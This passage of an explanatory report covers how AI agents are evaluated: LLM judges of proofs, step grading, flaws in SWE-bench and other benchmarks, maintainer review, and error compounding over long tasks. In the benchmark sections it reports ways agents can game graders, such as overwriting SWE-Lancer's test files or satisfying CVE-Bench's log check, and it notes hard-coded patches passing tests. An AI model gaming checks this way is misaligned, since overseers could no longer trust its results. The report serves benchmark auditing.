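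*Beyond Benchmarks* reports better results. On the 2026 Olympiad, GPT-5.4's grades agreed closely with the human-reviewed ones. This was a large improvement on 2025, when o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points and human judges gave them 0.9. Claude Opus 4.6 still overrated its own proofs, giving them 59% where people gave them 47%. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of proofs. Kong and colleagues kept proofs that had received conflicting grades in repeated automatic grading and removed the easy ones, so their judges would presumably do better on an ordinary sample.

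A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily good at judging them. On 31 doctoral problems that Kong and colleagues used for both tasks, models that wrote better proofs also tended to catch more invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But overall judging scores were only weakly correlated with proof-writing scores (0.21), because some strong provers rejected too many valid proofs.

### Step grading for agents

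Chen and colleagues point out that a single pass-or-fail result is less informative the longer the task. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied step grading to agents that use tools. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total. Two experts independently labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89% of the steps.

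The experts gave each step one of three labels: +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The 0 label exists because agents have to explore. An agent that opens a sensible web address and finds the page missing has wasted a step but has not made an error.

After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the importer's supplier run, the wrong identification at step 3 would get −1, and so would opening the wrong contract and scheduling the false payment. If the agent noticed the mix-up and fixed the ledger at step 30, that step would get +1.

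In attempts that succeeded, the share of steps labeled wrong ranged from 3.8% on a benchmark of software function calls to 14.0% on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. A grader that checked only the result would have passed all these attempts and missed the errors. In failed attempts, the share was between 32% and 65%.

The experts could see official solutions and suggested labels from three language models, which may have influenced them. To check this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. The new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps, slightly below the agreement between the original experts, so the influence seems to have been modest.

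Twenty LLM judges then tried to reproduce the labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labeled 81.6% of the steps correctly, but it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in only 65.8% of the trajectories. On the longest quarter of trajectories, where an early mistake can affect the most later steps, accuracy at finding the first error dropped by 11 to 22 points, depending on the judge.

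Fan and colleagues describe what the judges missed:

- factual errors and breaches of the rules, especially small ones buried in long passages of text
- flawed reasoning, such as repeating a failed action without changing the approach
- misuse of tools, including choosing the wrong tool or writing a malformed request

The judges also marked some good steps wrong by imposing constraints that the task did not contain. They had the most trouble with exploratory steps, because the value of a search often becomes clear only later.

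Imperfect step labels can still be useful. In one experiment, judges picked the best of eight attempts at each web research task. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, picked a successful attempt 56.6% of the time when it predicted only the outcome and 64.2% when it also used step labels. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

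### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate step grader can raise mostly false alarms, because most of the steps it checks are sound. The importer's 200 invoices in a month, at five steps each, make 1,000 steps. Suppose 5% of those steps are wrong, and a grader catches 90% of the wrong steps but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would then flag 45 wrong steps and 95 sound ones.

There are 50 wrong steps, of which the grader flags 45. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound steps. That makes 140 flags, of which 45 are real errors, or about 32%. In general, if a share b of steps is wrong, and the grader flags a share c of the wrong steps and f of the sound ones, the share of flags that are real errors is

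bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

The grader is still useful. Someone who checks the 140 flagged steps finds 45 of the 50 errors without reading the other 860 steps. But about two in three flags are false alarms, so the person checking them may start to dismiss flags too quickly.

The problem gets worse as agents improve. If only 1% of the steps are wrong, the same grader flags 9 real errors and 99 sound steps, so about 8% of its flags are real. With an equally good grader, reviewers of a better agent therefore check a similar number of flags but find far fewer errors.

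The same arithmetic applies to whole proofs. The table shows how often a rejection would be justified if half of the proofs were invalid and if only 5% were, based on the rates Kong and colleagues measured.

| Judge | Invalid proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected | Justified rejections, 50% invalid | Justified rejections, 5% invalid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 21.1% | 78% | 15% |
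| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 91% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 catches the most invalid proofs, but its rejections are the least reliable. The better judge depends on whether missing an error is worse than reviewing a valid proof unnecessarily. Because half of the proofs in the test set are faulty, every judge's rejections also look more reliable than they would be in work where faults are rare.

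Running the judge repeatedly can catch more errors. Kong and colleagues' automatic grader checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight checks do. This raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only slightly, from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight checks had been independent, the share of valid proofs accepted would have dropped to about 19% (0.814⁸). The checks evidently repeated each other's judgements most of the time, so they provide far less evidence than eight separate experts would.

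### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proof is the strongest remedy for hidden errors in mathematics. The writer states the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The program rejects an unproved step, however plausible it sounds. If the program accepts the proof and has no bugs, the proof establishes the formal statement.

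But the formal statement has to match the intended one. Suppose someone asks whether n² + n + 41 is always prime, and the translation into Lean includes the condition n < 40. Lean will accept a correct proof of that statement, although the original claim is false. Lean's conventions can also cause mismatches. For natural numbers, it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning without any visible error.

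A person therefore still has to compare the two statements, though reading a short statement is much easier than checking a long proof. In MathArena's test of formal proof, a language model translates results from recent papers into Lean, and an expert checks each translation. Another program makes sure that models don't exploit Lean's syntax to change what the statement means.

Formal proofs are also much harder to produce. GPT-5.5 proved 17% of the 41 statements in that test, and *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that a single proof may require thousands of lines of code. *FaithSieve* explores a compromise that uses formal checks as evidence of where an ordinary written proof first goes wrong.

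Much less of bookkeeping can be checked formally. A program can verify that debits equal credits, but the ledger still balances if the agent converts a €10,000 invoice at last month's exchange rate. Formal rules also can't determine whether a bill came from Harlow Supply or Harlow Supplies.

### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Step grading examines the text a model wrote, which may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. Petrov and colleagues' judges, for instance, saw only the finished proofs, not the longer reasoning the models had generated first. This hardly matters for a proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

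Whether an explanation gives the real reason for a decision matters more when people use it to predict what a system will do next. Suppose the importer's agent flags an invoice and writes that the price differs from the contract. The price does differ, so a step grader accepts the explanation. But the agent may have flagged the invoice because its layout resembled earlier faulty ones, and would have done so at any price. It could then miss a wrong price on an invoice with a different layout. Reading the explanation more closely wouldn't reveal this. A tester could correct the price, leave the layout alone and run the agent several more times to see whether it still flags the invoice.

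## Does passing an automated check mean the work is good?

Evaluators can run software to see what it does, which they can't do with a proof or a written explanation. Many of the best-known benchmarks for AI agents therefore use programming tasks that a program can grade. A pass shows that the code gave the right results in the cases the tests covered, but not whether it handles other cases or whether the software's maintainers would want it.

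### How hidden tests grade a patch

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts with an issue (a bug report or feature request) on the code-hosting site GitHub that a human developer has already resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the developer's changes, and has to write its own changes to resolve it.

The patch must then pass every test in a set that the agent never sees, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should keep passing if the patch hasn't broken anything they cover.

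Suppose the importer's bookkeeping program wrongly converts invoices dated the first of a month at the previous month's exchange rate. A hidden test enters a €10,000 invoice dated April 1 and expects $10,800. A patch that writes the rate 1.08 into the code would pass, but it would get invoices wrong as soon as the rate changed. A correct patch could also fail. If the human developer put the fix in a new function called "monthly_rate" and the test calls it by name, every patch without a function with that name fails, even though the issue never mentioned one.

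These two kinds of error can cancel out in a score. If an agent properly fixes 60 of 100 issues, and the tests reject 10 of its good patches and accept 10 of its bad ones, it still scores 60%. The score is right, but 10 of the 60 patches that passed are bad.

### Bad patches that pass

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, all of which had passed every test. They judged that 31.08% had passed because the tests were weak. Most of these patches were incorrect or incomplete, and a few changed different files or functions from the human fix. For another 32.67%, the issue or the comments below it contained the solution, so the agent could have copied it.

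The agent is long out of date, and the method has a weakness because a patch that changes a different file isn't necessarily wrong. Excluding all the suspicious patches cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, or to 5.49% according to another figure in the paper. Much of that drop comes from excluding patches where the solution had leaked, and those patches may have been correct.

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had judged clear and fairly tested. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied passing patches by three agents on this set. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so they first ran each project's full test suite, which showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish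 each patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from it.

An issue may allow more than one behavior, so a patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong. From this and the failures on the full test suites, they estimated that the benchmark had inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

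One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and created a point with real coordinates, SymPy wrongly raised an error saying the coordinates were imaginary. The human developer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error but also made SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates, which the benchmark's tests did not detect.

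Newer work suggests that the tests are still weak. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automatic auditor to look for tests that the human fix would pass and the agent's patch would fail. The auditor found such tests for 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Proof* treats all of these patches as wrong, but Wang and colleagues' manual check suggests that many could be acceptable alternatives. Like their 29.6%, the 26.8% is therefore closer to the share of patches that behave differently from the human fix than to the share that are certainly wrong.

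*SWE-ABS* (2026) proposes strengthening the tests in two stages. The first generates tests for code that a patch affects but the existing tests never run. The second creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests to reject them. Stricter tests can also reject more good patches, so the new tests must not depend on incidental details of the human fix.

### Good patches that fail

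By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem didn't specify, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the problem didn't mention.

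One problem came from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function, "get_annotation", that the description doesn't mention, so many valid patches fail before the tests start. Another came from a pull request that fixed three bugs in SymPy, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already scored 80.9%.

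Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Passing an unfair test can be evidence that a model has seen the answer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

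It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which was that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Over eight months, leading models' pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

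That is possible partly because some broken tasks have tests that are too easy. The engineers named such tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. The first audit was even less suited to finding tests that are too easy, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

OpenAI has an interest here, since overly strict tests lower its models' scores. But *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) also finds that many rejected patches may be good. It uses less strict tests to regrade failed patches from the 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified. On problems with suspect tests, 61% of 2,186 patches passed in one version of the experiment and 49% in another. Relaxing a test can let more patches through even if the original was fair, so the experiment includes a comparison group of 417 patches on problems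 without suspect tests. In that group, 29% passed in the first version and 0% in the second.

### Checking the benchmark first

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases its Agentic Benchmark Checklist on problems like these. The checklist has three parts. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has completed the task. The third covers whether the benchmark's designers report its limitations.

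The researchers applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The resulting distortions ran in both directions:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
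| τ-bench (airline customer service) | On impossible requests, leaving the database unchanged counts as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant content in answers, and its LLM judge accepts some empty replies | Overstated by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
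| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Understated by 28 points for one leading agent |

The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could score by cheating. The KernelBench figure is more troubling in a way, because it comes from regrading code that an AI system actually produced.

Several items on the checklist take little effort. Designers can write a program that solves each task to prove that a solution exists, and they can investigate when agents fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. They should also check parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to change. For example, a grader that checks only for the right payment in the importer's ledger would pass an agent that posted the payment but also deleted another entry.

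Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the intruder makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that the command had run, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5 points.

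A benchmark could meet every item on the checklist and still accept code that nobody would want to use, if its stated task left out much of what makes code usable.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR compared hidden tests with a fuller review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's patches passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then read 15 patches and found none that a project could add to its code without further work.

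Only four of those 15 patches had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had therefore done something useful, even though none of its work was ready.

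Four patches by an older model are weak evidence, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a stronger study. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

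The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their scores from the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

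The adjustment assumes that maintainers are too strict with AI and human patches in the same proportion. The comparison also favors the human patches, because people could revise theirs after feedback, while each agent had a single attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the code quality problems.

Finishing touches explain only part of the gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

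The maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are more likely. METR's sample is also small, so the true rate among similar issues could be as high as 19%.

All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed. METR found signs that models' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than on the tests. That result is fragile, and it lost statistical significance when METR included only models that led the field when released.

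### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research is harder to grade than a patch, because nobody can write the tests in advance. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data has shifted away from what the model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to cover its own usage and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

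The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, though a grader that checked only whether the experiments ran and the numbers could be reproduced would have found little wrong.

In the paper on shifting data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example, like generalizing from a few odd numbers to all of them. Both papers also relied too heavily on hand-picked or artificial data. Both exceeded the nine-page limit, an error a simple program could have caught.

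The agents could also get feedback from AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the faults the experts later found. But it listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same weaknesses. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5.

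### Tests, rubrics, judges and experts

Evaluators who want more than a hidden test can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a person or an LLM judge to score separately. They can also ask an LLM judge or an expert for an overall verdict. These methods differ in cost, in how far graders agree, and in what they miss:

| Method | Cost of grading one more attempt | Evidence on agreement | What it tends to miss |
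|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Almost nothing | Normally the same verdict every time | Cases that no test covers, and qualities such as readability |
| Rubric | Depends on who applies it | Depends on who applies it | Faults that its authors didn't foresee |
| LLM judge | From little to hundreds of dollars | When auditing SWE-Bench Pro, agents and engineers agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases | Subtle errors, and which faults matter most |
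| Expert review | Minutes to days of skilled work | Maintainers accepted 68% of human patches that projects had already merged | Faults outside the expert's knowledge or the time available |

Checking hidden tests takes much more work than running them. OpenAI's first audit took at least 828 individual reviews by software engineers, and the second took 1,430.

A rubric can catch faults that hidden tests miss. In its 2025 review, METR used a rubric covering five kinds of fault, including poor documentation, and counted a patch as ready only if it had none. Adding up points is riskier, because one serious fault can ruin otherwise good work. The paper on personas got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and was still a clear rejection.

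Different LLM judges can give the same work different verdicts. One reviewing tool available to Kirgis and colleagues' agents recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. The agents gave too much weight to the favorable reviews and cited them in their final reports. It is also unclear whether the critical tools could recognize good work, because both papers were bad and a judge that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Zhu and colleagues advise designers to compare a judge with human graders before relying on it, and to check that agents can't manipulate it.

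Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to list, but they also disagree with each other. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust a narrow acceptance or rejection, but a weaker reason to doubt the verdicts on the two AI-written papers, because those papers were far below the standard for acceptance and the reviewers were confident in their scores.

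Random disagreement also matters less in an average over many patches. A more serious objection is that experts may consistently apply standards that the task never stated. A maintainer who rejects a working patch for its style is like a test that requires a particular function name. METR allowed for one such standard by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had instructed the agents to write them properly, but code quality still counted.

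It is reasonable to expect an AI agent to follow conventions visible in a project's existing code, since a human newcomer would have to follow them too. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro similarly treated a requirement as fair if an agent could work it out from nearby code, even if the task description omitted it. By that standard, a maintainer can fairly reject a patch for ignoring the project's usual style, but not for breaking a rule that only the maintainer knows.

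Evaluators can also combine the methods by testing every attempt automatically and asking experts to review a random sample of those that pass. Suppose the importer's agent passes its automatic checks on all 200 invoices, and an accountant reviews 20 of them and finds two wrong. The best estimate is that 10% of the passing entries are wrong, but with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. A larger sample would allow a more precise correction to the pass rate, but that correction might not apply to another agent. For example, METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, so a correction based on the Claude models' patches would have made GPT-5 look better than it was.

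## Why do small error rates ruin long tasks?

An accountant who reviews 20 invoices can estimate how often the agent gets an invoice wrong, but the importer also needs to know how often a whole month will be free of errors. That depends on how many steps the month takes. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, every one of them must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and all n succeed with probability

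p^n.

This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated attempts. Its value falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Reconciling a month's 200 invoices at five steps each takes 1,000 steps. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would complete the month without an error only a little more than one time in three. To complete it without an error nine times in ten, the agent could average only about one error in 9,500 steps.

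### From step accuracy to task length

To find how long a task a system can finish, set p^n equal to the required success rate s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a system has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error when p is 99%, and about 693 steps when p is 99.9%. The number of steps is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 0.69/e when the error rate e = 1 − p is small, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. If a user needs a 90% chance of success, the same two systems can complete only about 10 and 105 steps.

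On a test of 100 single steps, the two systems would average 99 and 99.9 marks. That difference looks negligible, and the weaker system would get full marks 37% of the time. A short test can therefore easily miss a tenfold difference in the length of task the systems can finish.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is, because each doubling of task length shows up as a smaller gain on a short test. To double its 50% length from 64 steps to 128, a model has to raise its step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. Doubling it again to 256 steps takes less than 0.3 of a percentage point more.

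They also measured how long models could keep up a very simple task. Each model got a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then received one word per turn and had to keep a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. First-turn accuracy was a poor guide to longer runs partly because step accuracy fell as the task went on.

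Models that reasoned before answering did far better when they received many words at once. GPT-5 could handle over 2,100 steps, and the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4, could handle 432. If both models finish tasks of that length half the time, the simple formula gives per-step accuracies of 99.97% and 99.84%.

### Catching mistakes

So far every error has been fatal. But the agent that picked the wrong Harlow company could still notice before it schedules the transfer. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate is

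e(1 − r).

If a system makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.2%, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 82%. The task length at which it succeeds half the time grows from 69 steps to 346. In general, repairing a fraction r of errors multiplies this length by about 1/(1 − r), so raising r from 80% to 90% would double it.

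A test of single steps measures an agent's error rate, e, but not the share of errors it repairs, r, because the test ends before the agent can notice a mistake. Two agents could both score 99% on such a test, yet one could finish a 100-step task 37% of the time and the other 82%. For long tasks, r can matter more than any difference in step accuracy that a short test could detect.

The share of errors that an agent repairs can be low. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to recover from errors, first measured how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered unaided. An LLM judge found that the model repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps and fixed every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained any. With e = 1%, repairing 18.74% of errors would raise success over 100 steps only from 37% to 44%. Larger models may do better, and the figures depend on the judge's ability to spot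 errors and repairs.

An agent also has to correct an error before the run fails irreversibly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) classifies a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In the paper's illustrative example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never recovers from errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step after an error, about 60% do.

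The shorter formula gives nearly the same answer. At each step, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so the share that recovers in time is r = 25/30, or 83%. The effective error rate is then 0.5%, and the chance of success over 100 steps is about 61%. The importer's agent has weeks to correct a ledger entry but little time to correct a payment.

Checking can also do harm, because an agent may "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils a share f of its correct steps, the effective error rate becomes

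e(1 − r) + (1 − e)f.

With e = 1%, r = 80% and f = 1%, the chance of success over 100 steps is 30%, lower than with no checking. This concern is realistic because Chen and colleagues report that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model has outside evidence, such as a test result.

### LeCun's argument

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on those before it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this way of writing makes long answers unreliable. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, draws all possible answers as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

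(1 − e)^n.

He concludes that language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The p^n model can treat each token as a step, so even a single answer can have many steps. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that with an error rate of 0.1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 700 tokens, or roughly every page of text.

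LeCun has acknowledged that the argument assumes errors are independent. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that his September 2025 slides state this assumption beside the formula. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls it "a very strong assumption". The interviewer asked whether the truth in the training data might pull a model back toward correct answers. LeCun replied that training can cover the questions most people ask, but not the enormous number of unusual ones.

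The conclusion also requires the risk per token to stay above some fixed level. Let e_t be the chance that token t makes the answer irrecoverably wrong, given that no earlier token has. The chance of a correct answer is then always

(1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_n).

If the error rate e_t is the same at every token t, the probability that an n-token answer is fully correct, which is the product of the (1 − e_t) terms, shrinks exponentially with n. But if e_t = 1/(t + 1)², the product equals (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which never falls below one half. So generating text token by token doesn't necessarily make long answers fail. One long correct answer doesn't refute LeCun's argument either, because a constant error rate could be tiny. A better test is to measure how the success rate changes as answers get longer.

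### Are only a few tokens decisive?

One reply is that most tokens carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is about

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

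where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, that would make 90 of them key. With a 1% error rate on those and none on the others, the answer would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried the same 1% risk.

The decay is still exponential if k stays at 9% of n. To escape it, k must grow more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three cases:

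- If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n.
- If k grows with the square root of n, success falls faster than that but more slowly than an exponential.
- If k stops growing, success stops falling.

They offer this slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark. The 9% figure doesn't support it, since a stable share would mean k grows in proportion to n. The hypothesis is plausible for an essay that develops a single idea, but it fits bookkeeping poorly because each of the importer's 200 invoices needs its own decision about who sent it.

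### Are errors independent?

Experiments on repetitive tasks show that errors are not independent. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested three models on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula for independent errors fitted the results poorly. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, and cause a mistake when their total crosses a threshold.

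Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate and the number of plausible directions in which an answer can go wrong. With two such directions and a noise rate v, it simplifies to

success = 1 − exp(−1/(vn²)).

The table compares this with independent errors, with v chosen so that both formulas give 50% at 69 steps:

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 82% | over 99.9% |
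| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.3% |

If errors accumulate this way, a test at length 20 would show almost perfect performance and no sign of the later drop. The formula fitted most tasks well, but it deviated in some and failed completely in one. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster than independent errors would predict. Accuracy usually dropped sharply at a length between 10 and 300, far too short for the text to exceed the models' length limits. Both studies use artificial tasks that a model could solve by writing a short program, so their accuracy curves may not apply to office work.

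### Can a model get back on course?

Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether it describes models that can check their work. The post proposes a model with two states, on course and off course, and a chance c of returning at each step. In the long run, the system is on course a share

c / (c + e)

of the time. With e = 1% and c = 5%, that is 83%, and it doesn't fall further as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes testing whether this fits success rates at different lengths better than LeCun's formula does, using a checker such as Lean, but the post reports no results.

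The model leaves out irreversible errors. If every step carries even a small, constant risk of one, the chance of success again falls exponentially towards zero, though more slowly. Wang and colleagues' version includes an irreversible state, so it more closely matches the work of an agent that sends payments.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) partly agrees with LeCun, but finds that the rate of decline depends on how strongly the parts of an output depend on each other. An error in code often affects only nearby lines, where a checker can catch it, while an early error in a poem can spoil everything after it. By that reasoning, a wrong exchange rate on one invoice does limited damage, while a wrong entry in the supplier list affects every later invoice from that company. However, Majumdar assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error without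 an outside checker, so the analysis cannot show that models are unable to correct themselves.

LeCun's claim that long answers must fail is much stronger than his formula supports. In a later debate, The Decoder reports, he mainly raised a different objection, that predicting tokens works for language but not for the continuous physical world.

### When the assumptions fail

Real tasks break all four assumptions behind p^n. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps average step accuracy at 99% before any repairs. The simple model gives a 37% chance of success over 100 steps.

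| Assumption | An example that breaks it | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---:|
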